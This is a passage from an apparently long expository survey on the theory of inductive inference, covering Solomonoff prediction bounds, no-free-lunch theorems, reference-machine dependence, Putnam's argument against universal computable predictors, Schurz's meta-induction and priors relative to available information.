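Every sequence has some long program that predicts it perfectly because the program contains the sequence. For a million patternless bits, that program is about a million bits long, so the bound allows it to outperform the learner by one bit per prediction. Program length can also overstate a predictor's possible advantage. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a predictor that consists of ordinary source code and an endless list of random bits, neither tailored to the data. Its program is infinitely long, yet its possible advantage is small. They prove a sharper bound, which limits a predictor's advantage to the information about the data that its code contains and the learner lacks.

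### Solomonoff's bounds on prediction error

The bound on log loss also limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a program of $\ell$ bits generates the sequence deterministically. A competitor that runs this program has no loss, so the total log loss of the mixture $M$ is at most $\ell$ bits, however long the sequence. If the learner always guesses the bit to which $M$ gives the higher probability, then whenever it is wrong, $M$ gave the true bit a probability of at most 1/2. Each mistake therefore adds at least one bit to the loss, so the learner makes at most $\ell$ mistakes.

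Most real sequences are noisy, and then even someone who knows the source can only give probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the true distribution, and suppose that some program computes it. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the universal predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives the bound for sequences of bits as, up to a constant,

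$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\!\left[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for the bits before step $t$ and the average is over sequences from the true source. (Rathmanner and Hutter's version is twice as large because it adds the squared errors for both bits.) If the source has a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347. The predicted probability can then be off by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps on average, in a sequence of any length. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes Solomonoff's bound as the key result that justifies his method for long sequences of low complexity.

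Good probabilities also lead to good decisions. Suppose each guess has a loss between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. Let $L_\mu$ be the total expected loss of someone who knows the true distribution and makes the best possible guesses, and $L_M$ that of someone who uses $M$ instead. Hutter's 2007 paper proves a bound that, with the universal weights, becomes

$$\sqrt{L_M} \le \sqrt{L_\mu} + \sqrt{2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}.$$

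Again take a source of 1,000 bits, with noise that makes even the informed guesser wrong 10% of the time. Over a million guesses, the informed guesser makes 100,000 mistakes on average, and the universal predictor makes at most about 125,000. Over a billion guesses, the universal predictor makes at most 0.75% more mistakes than the informed guesser. Without noise, $L_\mu$ is 0 and the limit is about $1.4\,K(\mu)$ mistakes, which matches the figure in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The direct count above gives a slightly tighter limit.

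People often call Solomonoff's method optimal, which can mean several things. Hutter shows that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any predictor with a lower loss in one environment must have a higher loss in another. This is a weak property, because a mixture with any other positive weights has it too, including one that favours long programs. The regret bound is more informative because it limits how much the method's loss on the actual data can exceed each rival's, and this limit is small for every rival with a short program. Even so, as Ebtekar and colleagues put it, we cannot be sure that the universal predictor will be accurate, only that no realistic alternative will be substantially better.

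These bounds also limit only the total error, not when the errors happen. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a sequence that repeats one complicated image. The image's shortest description has about a million bits, so the bound allows on the order of a million errors. After the first copy, though, the rest of the sequence has a very short description (repeat what came before), so few errors can remain. They report a general bound on future error that depends on the complexity of the source given everything observed so far. This bound can still be large after a long run of accurate predictions if the source is about to do something new and complicated.

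The probability that $M$ gives to a 0 after $n$ ones need not fall smoothly as $n$ grows. It is roughly $2^{-K(n)}$, where $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $n$. A 0 is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of these probabilities over all $n$ is finite.

### Classification without feedback

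Solomonoff's bounds rely on feedback after every prediction, but in standard classification the learner gets none after training. A learner that generalises wrongly to the remaining inputs can therefore repeat the same mistake on all of them.

Young also points out that a training set usually has no meaningful order. To treat the examples as one sequence, the learner has to put them in some order, and that order may add a pattern of its own, for instance if someone has sorted them. Young's alternative treats each example as a separate sequence from the same unknown source. It starts with weights on all universal machines and increases the relative weight of those that gave the training examples high probabilities. The total excess log loss over the true source is at most $-\log_2$ of that source's initial weight, so the average excess per example goes to zero as the dataset grows. Young proves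 that every prior of this kind is equivalent to one of Solomonoff's, with a suitable choice of machine.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, with two labels. Every learner's expected error on unseen inputs is 1/2 under the uniform distribution, but they prove that some learner does better under Solomonoff's prior.

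For the proof, suppose that the $N$ inputs are in a fixed order and the training set contains all but the last $k$. (The paper allows any $k$ inputs to be missing, but the last step of its proof needs them to come late in the order.) If every training label is 1, the learner predicts 1 for the rest. Otherwise, it ignores the data and predicts one fixed label, 0 or 1, for every unseen input. The errors of these two constant predictions add up to 1 on any function, so the better one has an average error of at most 1/2 in these cases.

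It remains to show that the learner's expected error is below 1/2 when all the training labels are 1. One short program prints 1s forever, so the function that is 1 everywhere has probability at least some fixed $\delta > 0$, however large $N$ is. The learner makes no mistakes on this function. Every other possible function has its first 0 among the last $k$ inputs. A sequence has only one first 0, so the probabilities of a first 0 at position 1, position 2 and so on add up to at most 1, and they must shrink towards zero. For a large enough $N$, the probability that the first 0 is among the last $k$ inputs is therefore below $\delta/2$. The expected error is then less than $(1-\delta)/2 + \delta/2 = 1/2$.

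Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The learner has seen the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs, and it exploits only one pattern, the constant function. If $\delta$ is 0.001, the proof cannot guarantee an expected error below 0.4995. Lattimore and Hutter also doubt that even the best learner would do well under Solomonoff's prior with badly chosen training data.

### Choosing the simplest function that fits

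Their more useful result is about a learner that picks the simplest function that agrees with all the training labels and uses it to label everything else. They measure simplicity by the universal probability of the function's list of labels, on a machine that can also read the list of inputs. Access to the inputs matters when, for example, the inputs are a long, irregular list of binary strings and the label of each is its last bit. The list of labels may look random on its own, but a very short program can produce it from the inputs.

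Write $K_f$ for this complexity of the true function $f$, in bits, and let $\theta$ be the share of the $N$ inputs in the training set. Someone chooses the training inputs at random, for example by tossing a biased coin for each one. Apart from small corrections to $\theta$, the share of unseen inputs that the learner gets wrong is then less than

$$\frac{2K_f + 2(\log_2 N + \log_2\log_2 N) + c}{N(1-\theta)\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\theta}},$$

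where $c$ is a constant that depends on the machine. For small $\theta$ and large $N$ this is roughly $2K_f$ divided by the number of training examples. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in their bounds to be around 100 to 500 each on a natural machine. Suppose there are a million inputs, the learner sees 5% of the labels, $f$ has a complexity of 100 bits and $c$ is 1,000. The learner then gets under 2% of the other 950,000 inputs wrong. Most of that allowance comes from $c$, so on small problems the bound can be useless.

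The proof uses the randomness of the training set. The list of inputs that the coin tosses selected is incompressible, meaning that no description of it can be much shorter than its entropy, the average length that the best possible code needs. Suppose the learner picks a function $g$ that differs from $f$ on many inputs. Since $g$ must agree with $f$ on every training input, anyone who knows both functions also knows that the inputs where they differ were not in the training set. Each such input shortens the description of the list by at least $\log_2\frac{1}{1-\theta}$ bits. Describing the two functions takes at most $2K_f$ bits, since $g$ is at least as simple as $f$, and the total saving cannot be much greater than this because the list is incompressible. With 5% of the inputs in the training set ($\theta = 0.05$), each mistake saves about 0.074 bits, so if $2K_f$ is 200 bits, $g$ can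 make at most about 2,700 mistakes, ignoring constants.

Lattimore and Hutter also show how a bad choice of training data can make this learner fail. In their example, the inputs are the 16 binary strings from 0000 to 1111, and each string's label is its first bit. If the training set consists of the first eight strings, from 0000 to 0111, every label is 0, and the simplest function that fits is probably 0 everywhere. The learner then gets all eight remaining strings wrong, which is worse than guessing, even though the true function is very simple. If the training set is chosen by coin tosses, it will very likely include strings from both halves, and the learner will probably find the right rule. If only the strings near the middle are missing from the training set, the learner's predictions should be uncertain only for those strings.

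The incompressibility argument fails for the bad training set because "the first eight" is already a very short description. It leaves nothing to compress, so the argument doesn't limit the learner's mistakes. (With only 16 inputs, the choice of machine could also change which function counts as simplest. Lattimore and Hutter say this problem disappears for natural machines once there are more than about 1,000 inputs.) A preference for simplicity therefore needs suitable data as well as a simple target, and random sampling is one way to get such data.

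### When some inputs are more common than others

Some inputs may also be much more common than others, which can reduce the amount of data a learner needs even if nothing is known about the target function. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, measure this with Rényi entropy. If $Q(x)$ is the probability of input $x$, the exponential of the Rényi entropy is

$$e^{H_\alpha(Q)} = \Big(\sum_x Q(x)^\alpha\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

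for a chosen $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It acts as an effective number of inputs. If $N$ inputs are equally likely, it is $N$ for every $\alpha$. If the inputs have the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, there are infinitely many of them, but with $\alpha=1/2$ the effective number is only about 5.8.

Under a standard version of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, every learner can fail if it has at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs. Suzuki and Wang replace the number of possible inputs with the effective number of inputs. For any learner and any number $n_0$, they show that $n_0$ examples are not enough for some target function and some input distribution with an effective number of at most $2n_0$. With two labels, the learner's expected error is at least 1/4. Their proof makes $2n_0$ inputs equally likely and gives all others probability zero. The learner sees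 at most half of those inputs, and some target function makes it wrong at least half the time on the rest.

With a million equally likely inputs, the standard theorem rules out guaranteed success with 500,000 examples or fewer. If we know only that the effective number is at most 2,000, the new theorem rules it out with 1,000 examples or fewer. Suzuki and Wang also prove a positive result for deterministic learners that ignore the order of their examples. When the number of examples exceeds the effective number by a large factor, which depends mainly on the accuracy required, a learner's error on new data is probably not much higher than on its training data, whatever the size of the model. Here the effective number counts combinations of input and label, so random labels increase it. With ten possible labels, replacing the true labels with random ones increases the data their bound requires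 at least tenfold.

This is a different kind of advantage from the one Solomonoff's prior gives. Suzuki and Wang's theorem still allows any target function, and the learner is tested on new draws from $Q$, which may repeat training inputs. If a few inputs make up most of the draws, a lookup table of their labels will do well. On inputs it has never seen, every learner still performs at chance when averaged uniformly over target functions. Suzuki and Wang also concede that their theory cannot explain the success of existing large models, because estimating the entropy reliably would take at least as much data as learning successfully. Photographs and paragraphs of text rarely repeat exactly, so their effective number of inputs is likely to be enormous, and a learner also needs a bias towards some target functions over others.

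## Whether any prior can be justified without assumptions

Solomonoff's bounds limit a learner's regret only against predictors with short programs, and which programs count as short depends on the reference machine. Solomonoff's prior is also uncomputable. Defenders of universal priors have answers to these objections, but each answer either adds an assumption about the world or gives a weaker guarantee.

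### Dependence on the reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can be enough to reverse a prediction. Suppose a learner has seen ten 0s. On an ordinary machine, a program that prints 0s forever is shorter than one that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s, so the learner expects another 0. Now suppose a different machine starts by reading the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, it prints ten 0s followed by 1s forever. If it is 0, it runs the rest of the program as the ordinary machine would. On this machine, the shortest program that fits the data is the single bit 1, so the learner expects a 1 next.

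The new machine is still universal, and ordinary programs are only one bit longer on it. But the switching sequence now has a prior probability of at least 1/2. If the ordinary prior gives a string of ten 0s a probability of 1%, then after ten 0s a learner with the new machine assigns a probability of about 99% to the next bit being 1.

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every observed emerald fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The green hypothesis is simpler in English, but another language could have a basic word for grue and need a longer definition for green. Program length therefore gives no reason to expect green emeralds unless there is already a reason to prefer one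 language.

If the eleventh bit is 0, the switching program is ruled out, and learners with the two machines make identical predictions from then on. The new machine has added exactly one bit to its user's total log loss. This is why the choice of machine matters little in the long run. However, the same trick works with a switch after ten million bits, and real learners always have a finite amount of data. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero if we fix two machines and let the sequence grow, but if we fix the sequence first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like.

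A preference for simplicity does not rule out any prior until one chooses a description language. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior amounts to a preference for simplicity in some language, because there is always a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest descriptions.

One remedy would be to find a natural machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes Markus Müller's attempt to do this by weighting each machine by how easily other machines can simulate it. The attempt failed because the weights never settle into a stable distribution. We could instead accept only machines that have a short translation into some standard machine, but then we would have to justify our choice of standard machine.

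A bad machine can do more lasting damage to an agent that acts than to a learner that only predicts. The learner would recover because it sees every outcome, whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. They put most of the prior weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain fixed rule, but never rewards it again if it deviates. An agent that follows the rule never tests this belief, so it keeps following the rule as long as the rule's expected reward stays above some small threshold. If the task is to predict bits and the rule gets only a third of them right, AIXI does too, which is worse than random guessing. This does not happen if the agent cares only about its next reward. With a threshold of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, ordinary programs are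 only about ten bits longer on the bad machine.

### Why no computable predictor is universal

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. Each bit of the sequence is the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability given the previous bits, or 0 if there is a tie. If the predictor is computable, so is this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the true bit a probability above 1/2.

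The sequence that defeats a sensible predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of a 1 as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ bits. To defeat it, each bit is set to the value the rule gives the lower probability, or to 0 if there is a tie. The estimate starts at 1/2, so the first bit is 0. The estimate is then 1/3, so the second bit is 1, which brings it back to 1/2. The resulting sequence is 010101..., a pattern most people would spot within a few bits.

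A predictor has a log loss of at least one bit per step on its own defeating sequence. A second predictor that runs the first and assigns probability 1 to the opposite of its prediction has no loss, so the first predictor's regret after a million steps is at least a million bits. We could add the second predictor to a mixture, but the new mixture is also a computable predictor, so another sequence defeats it. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine".

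Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, shows without averaging over any distribution that failure is also far more common than success. A method for guessing the next bit learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes. After the last mistake, the method's guesses determine the rest of the sequence. Each finite opening string therefore has only one continuation that the method guesses without error, so the method can learn only countably many of the uncountably many infinite bit sequences. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, such as the method that always guesses the opposite, which learns an entirely different set of sequences.

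We could be more lenient and require only that the proportion of mistakes shrinks to zero. A method then learns uncountably many sequences, but these are still rare in the sense that they form a meagre set. Topologists call a set meagre if, when two players take turns extending a sequence by as many bits as they like, the second player can always keep the sequence out of the set. Here, the second player can double the sequence's length on each turn with bits opposite to the method's guesses, so at least half the guesses so far are wrong after each of these turns, whatever the first player does. Belot also proves a version for computable methods and computable sequences, so the result doesn't depend on sequences that no computer could generate.

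Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. Its supporters reply that a computer can approximate it. By running more programs for longer, a computer can produce estimates of $M(x)$ that only rise towards the true value. But a prediction is a ratio, $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a ratio of two rising estimates can move in either direction.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no procedure can approach the predictor's probabilities steadily from below. If one could, we could use it to build a sequence by adding 1s until the procedure confirms that the predictor gives another 1 a probability above 1/2, then adding a 0 and repeating. The procedure always confirms this eventually, because a sequence that continued with 1s forever would be computable and the predictor would learn it. The sequence with the inserted 0s is also computable, but the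 predictor gives the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that it learns every computable sequence.

Anyone who uses an approximation must therefore decide when to stop calculating, without knowing how far the current estimate is from the true value. If they decide by a computable rule, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Nobody can follow a rule that is not computable. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

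Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory supports Occam's razor. The predictor learns every computable sequence because its mixture gives every rival predictor some positive weight, not because short programs get more weight. Generating the programs by tossing a biased coin gives exactly the same family of priors, even though a program's probability then depends on more than its length.

### Agreement between approximations

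Neth argues that the usual answers to two objections to universal priors, machine dependence and incomputability, undermine each other. The answer to machine dependence is that learners with different universal priors almost surely agree in the end. The answer to incomputability is that we can use computable approximations, but these approximations need not agree in the end.

The convergence theorem requires both priors to give probability zero to the same events. Every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, since the probability of the sequence that defeats it falls by at least half at each step. Two approximations can rule out different sequences. In an extreme case, one predictor treats every bit as a fair coin flip and another is certain that every bit will be 0. If every bit is in fact 0, the first always gives the next 0 a probability of 1/2 and the second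 always gives it a probability of 1. Neth also cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if two priors don't give probability zero to the same events, at least one of them must give positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they receive the same evidence.

We could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But they would then share the assumption that some computable patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions.

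Neth's argument shows that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, but it doesn't show how often useful ones would disagree. Two approximations might differ only on sequences that nobody will ever encounter, but to know this we would have to know something about the sequences people encounter.

### Learning the bias from experience

Using past experience to justify a bias is circular, which is David Hume's problem of induction. If we argue that we should keep preferring simple hypotheses because they have worked well in the past, we are using induction to justify induction. The philosopher Wesley Salmon pointed out that the opposite policy can support itself in the same way. Counter-induction is the policy of expecting the opposite of what has happened so far. It has mostly failed, so by its own standards it should succeed next time.

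Ebtekar and colleagues turn this into a counting result. Suppose there are $N$ learning problems, each with $n$ inputs and $k$ possible labels, and a learner has seen the complete target functions of the first $m$ problems. The remaining problems can have any target functions, which leaves

$$k^{(N-m)n}$$

possibilities. Exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ of them go with each possible function for the next problem. In the 19-point example from the first section, there are about $2\times10^{24}$ functions. Even if $f(x)=x$ was right in a thousand problems in a row, it is right in the next one in only one out of every $2\times10^{24}$ possible continuations.

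The proof needs no new mathematics. We can number all the functions and treat each problem's position in the list as an input and its function's number as the label. Learning from past problems then becomes an ordinary learning problem, so the original no-free-lunch count applies to it.

The result also applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each with a fixed function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers. Each day, the creatures receive one input, and only those whose function returns that same number survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor is right about those three. If all functions were equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new input, which is no better than chance.

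Real organisms did not begin with such a population. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones, so functions that simple circuits can compute were common from the start. This may explain why learning works, but the explanation relies on facts about physics that we know through induction.

Experience can still be useful despite the counting result. A learner that assumes different problems have something in common can use earlier problems to improve its bias for later ones, but it needs that assumption before it can learn anything from them.

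### Meta-induction

Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, tries to show that a certain strategy is optimal, rather than that induction is reliable. An optimal strategy does about as well as any available alternative, even if all of them do badly. Hans Reichenbach had tried to show that ordinary induction is optimal, but we can't rule out a clairvoyant who predicts better than any scientist. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods rather than events. If a clairvoyant's record is available and turns out to be better, the strategy follows the clairvoyant.

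In each round, several methods forecast the next event with a number between 0 and 1. The loss is also between 0 and 1, and could be the distance between the forecast and the outcome. The meta-inductivist forecasts a weighted average of the methods' forecasts. A method with a total loss of $L_i$ so far has the weight

$$w_i = e^{-\eta L_i},$$

where $\eta$ controls how quickly bad methods lose influence. With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, a good choice is $\eta \approx 0.043$. Each unit of loss then reduces a method's weight by about 4%, and a method that is 100 units behind the leader has only 1.4% of the leader's weight.

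For $m$ methods and a known number of rounds $n$, a standard result limits the meta-inductivist's regret against the best method to

$$L_{\text{meta}} - L_{\text{best}} \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta} + \frac{n\eta}{8} \;=\; \sqrt{\tfrac12\, n\ln m}, \qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln m}{n}}.$$

With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, this is about 107 units of loss, or roughly 0.01 per round. Schurz's version adjusts $\eta$ as it goes, so it doesn't require knowing the number of rounds in advance. Its bound is higher, about 269 units in this example. In both versions, the regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

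The proof keeps track of the total weight of all the methods. This starts at $m$ and can never fall below the weight of the best method, which ends at $e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}}$. When the meta-inductivist has a loss of $\ell$, methods with a large share of the weight must have done badly too, because the forecast is their average. The total weight therefore falls to at most $e^{-\eta\ell+\eta^2/8}$ times what it was. Over all rounds, this gives

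$$e^{-\eta L_{\text{best}}} \le m\,e^{-\eta L_{\text{meta}}+n\eta^2/8},$$

and taking logarithms gives the bound. Nothing in the proof depends on where the events come from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses them after seeing the forecasts.

Copying the most successful method so far has no such guarantee. Suppose one method always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the copier follows the 0 method in a tie. An adversary makes the first event 1, which puts the 1 method ahead, and then makes the second event 0, which restores the tie. If this continues, the copier is wrong every time, although each method is right half the time. A weighted average of the two forecasts stays close to 1/2 and loses about half a unit per round.

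A forecaster who has to choose between 0 and 1 cannot predict an average. The forecaster can choose at random, with probabilities based on the weights, but the bound then covers only the expected loss and requires that the events do not depend on the random choice. Schurz considers this requirement unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He proposes a group of forecasters who divide their guesses in proportion to the weights, so that their average loss has almost the same bound.

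Schurz then justifies ordinary induction in two steps. First, the regret bound is a mathematical reason to use meta-induction, whatever the world is like. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted better than the available non-inductive methods, so meta-induction supports using them for now. The argument is not circular, because the case for meta-induction doesn't rely on past success.

The usefulness of the guarantee depends on the methods in the pool. If all ten perform at chance, the weighted average may do so too, and Schurz agrees that meta-induction needs competent candidates. Including every method does not solve this. A pool with one method for each possible sequence of $n$ bits contains a perfect predictor, but it has $2^n$ methods, so the bound becomes about $0.59n$, which is worse than the $0.5n$ lost by forecasting 1/2 every time.

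### Why low regret is compatible with equal averages

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) accepts the regret bounds but denies that they conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. The theorems compare each method's expected performance in isolation, whereas regret depends on how the errors of different methods are related on the same data. Wolpert regards meta-induction as one of many free lunches that exploit such relationships.

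A calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose all sequences of 10,000 bits are equally likely, and the loss is the distance between forecast and outcome. A forecast of $p$ has a loss of $p$ if the next bit is 0 and $1-p$ if it is 1, so its expected loss is 1/2. Every method, including the meta-inductivist's, therefore has an expected total loss of 5,000.

However, different methods do best on different sequences. If ten methods make unrelated guesses of 0 or 1, their total losses have a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten averages about 4,923. The meta-inductivist's expected regret is then about 77, within the limit of 107. It does no better on average than any particular method, but it never does much worse than the best method on a given sequence.

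The meta-inductivist can also do much better than a particular method on some sequences. Suppose the pool contains only two methods, one that always forecasts 0 and one that always forecasts 1. The regret is then at most 59. If every bit is 1, the 0 method loses 10,000 units and the meta-inductivist loses at most 59, an advantage of at least 9,941. Since the two have equal averages over all sequences, the meta-inductivist must do worse than the 0 method on other sequences. It can never do more than 59 units worse on any one of them, so offsetting the advantage takes at least 169 sequences. Sweep and Branch, the search algorithms from the first section, showed a smaller asymmetry of the same kind. Meta-induction limits how badly a forecaster can do relative to the available methods, but it doesn't improve the forecaster's average over all sequences.

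Wolpert doubts that this justifies the induction scientists actually use. They consider only a few theories at a time and do not revise them after every observation, so the guarantees are weak in practice. He also claims that Schurz's account favours a prior on which all frequencies of 1s are equally likely. Schurz replies that meta-induction is not tied to any prior. The proof of the regret bound supports Schurz on this point, since it uses no probabilities for the events. But the bound gives no reason to expect accurate forecasts. It guarantees only that no available method would have done much better, which is not enough for someone who wants to know whether the next bridge will hold.

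### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald offer another way to reconcile the no-free-lunch theorems with the idea that some learning algorithms are better than others. The theorems treat a learning algorithm as a rule that works from data alone, so any bias must be part of the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that we should see many standard algorithms as taking two inputs: the data and a model, such as a set of candidate functions. The model contains the bias, and the user can choose a different model for each application.

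For example, suppose the model contains 1,000 functions with two possible labels, and the algorithm picks the one with the fewest errors on 10,000 training examples drawn independently from the same source as future cases. With probability at least 95%, every function's error rate on future cases is within 2.3 percentage points of its rate on the training examples. The chosen function is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best in the model. This holds for any set of 1,000 functions.

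An algorithm that picks the function with the most errors has no such guarantee, which is a reason to prefer the function with the fewest, even though both choices do equally well on unseen inputs in a uniform average over target functions. The guarantee is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem because nearly all target functions in that average look like noise. Even the best of the 1,000 functions is then usually wrong about half the time, so being close to the best gives very little advantage.

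The guarantee does not justify the model, so a doctor who uses the algorithm to predict a drug's effects still needs medical reasons to believe that some function in the model is accurate. Sterkenburg describes a similar view as the establishment position among Bayesians. On this view, rationality determines how people should revise their beliefs, but the prior is an assumption that they cannot justify in any absolute sense.

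Schurz's pool of methods plays the same role as the model here. In both cases, the learner does nearly as well as the best member of a given set, and the result depends on what the set contains. The set would need no separate justification if it included every method that anyone could actually use.

### A prior relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues try to construct such a set. They replace simplicity with accessibility. Information is accessible to someone if a short instruction is enough to find or reconstruct it using the information they already have. The text of *Hamlet* takes well over a million bits to write out, but a person with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command, and someone who has memorised the play needs only its name.

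They represent the available information as an endless string of bits, $q$, that every program can read. It could contain all the files on a computer and a copy of the web. Their prior $M^q$ is otherwise the same as Solomonoff's. The files in $q$ can include interpreters for other programming languages, so a program in one of those languages needs only a short extra instruction to find the right interpreter.

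Let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, and let $L$ be the total log loss. Their regret theorem is

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\;\le\; \log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c,$$

where $M^{p,q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference machine. The logarithm is the number of bits of loss that the learner would save if it could read the rival's code. Ebtekar and colleagues call this the algorithmic mutual information between the code and the data, given $q$.

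The proof compares the rival with a learner that can read both $p$ and $q$. One program in this learner's mixture ignores $q$ and runs the rival's code. That program has a fixed length, however long $p$ is, because it reads $p$ instead of containing it. By the same dominance argument as in Solomonoff's theory, this learner loses at most $c$ bits more than the rival. The learner that cannot read $p$ therefore loses at most $c$ bits more than the rival, plus the number of bits that access to $p$ would have saved.

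Suppose the rival is a language model stored in a ten-gigabyte file. If we measured the rival by the length of its code, it could have an advantage of up to 80 billion bits. If the file is on the web and we instead measure the rival by the length of a command that downloads it, a 50-character command limits the advantage to about 400 bits plus a constant. A rival whose code contains the answers to a secret test could do much better than the learner, but nobody could write it without knowing the answers.

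Ebtekar and colleagues prove a second theorem to support this last step. Suppose a program of $r$ bits uses $q$ and random coin tosses to generate the code of a new predictor. On average, that code contains at most $r$ bits plus a constant of information about the data beyond what is in $q$. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. If designing a predictor is a computable process that starts from the information in $q$, nobody can expect to design one that does much better than $M^q$.

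This argument assumes that all physical processes, including an engineer's thinking, are computable. It assumes nothing about the source of the data but, like Schurz's result, does not guarantee accurate predictions.

The theorem also covers only log loss. If the learner has to guess each bit instead of assigning it a probability, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which every guess based on $M^q$ is wrong. One of the two constant guesses, "always 0" or "always 1", is right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither contains any significant information about it. Ebtekar and colleagues consider such a sequence unnatural, because no program can compute it even with access to $q$. They suspect that a bound for other loss functions exists but have not proved one.

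The constant $c$ still depends on a reference machine. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that people who share a lot of knowledge could agree on a machine that keeps $c$ small, which seems reasonable for comparing programs that already exist. Their argument would not persuade someone who started with a grue-like language and had written all their files in it.

The learner's predictions also depend on whether past observations are part of $q$ or part of the sequence it is predicting. As a run of 0s in the sequence grows, the probability of a 1 tends towards zero. But if the 0s are only in $q$ and the learner starts a new sequence, the probability that the new sequence begins with a 1 stays above some fixed level, however many 0s are in $q$. Starting afresh gives the learner a separate regret bound for each new sequence, but the bound on its total regret grows with the number of sequences.

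$M^q$ is not computable, and the theorem sets no limit on the regret of a learner with realistic computing time. A computer can approximate $M^q$ by running all programs in parallel and giving each program of $n$ bits a share $2^{-n}$ of the time. This approximation eventually competes with any short, fast rival. But a rival that takes 400 bits to specify gets only one step in about $2.6\times10^{120}$, so the approximation could not compete even with a language model that anyone can download with a single command.

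## Optimisation under a universal prior

A universal prior gives some search algorithms an advantage over others, but it helps much less in optimisation than in prediction. Everitt and colleagues proved that there is a free lunch under such a prior whenever the set of inputs is large enough. They also proved that for every algorithm, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of inputs. This is because some functions have short programs even though their values at other inputs don't help locate the maximum.

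Their prior gives a target function $f$ the probability

$$\mathbf{m}(f) = c\cdot 2^{-K(f\mid X,Y)},$$

where $K(f\mid X,Y)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $f$ on a machine that can read the lists of possible inputs and values. The factor $c$ is at least 1 and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

### Why a free lunch exists

In *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, Streeter (2003) had already proved that a universal prior allows a free lunch. Streeter justifies favouring short programs by arguing that real target functions are highly compressible. For example, if a genetic algorithm has 500-byte candidates and 4-byte scores, a table of all the scores would take $2^{4005}$ bits, but the software that calculates a score might take only tens of megabytes.

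Streeter's proof uses a function that has a short program and many different shuffles. For example, if a function on 54 inputs alternates between 0 and 1 and has a 50-bit program, its probability is at least $2^{-50}$. Shuffling the inputs can turn it into any of about $1.9\times10^{15}$ functions. If all of these were as probable as the alternating function, their probabilities would add up to more than 1. Some shuffle must therefore be less probable, so the distribution is not block-uniform, and two algorithms differ under some performance measure.

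A cruder way to favour simplicity is to make all functions with programs of at most $k$ bits equally likely and exclude all others. There is again a free lunch if $k$ is large enough to include a function like the alternating one but too small to include all its shuffles. For 32-byte candidates and one-byte scores, Streeter's proof works for values of $k$ up to about $9\times10^{77}$.

Everitt and colleagues give a proof whose only condition is on the number of inputs. They compare needle-in-a-haystack functions that have their single 1, the needle, at different inputs. The function with its needle at the first input has a short program, whose length doesn't grow with the number of inputs. Suppose again that this program is 50 bits long. For most other positions, the program has to specify where the needle is.

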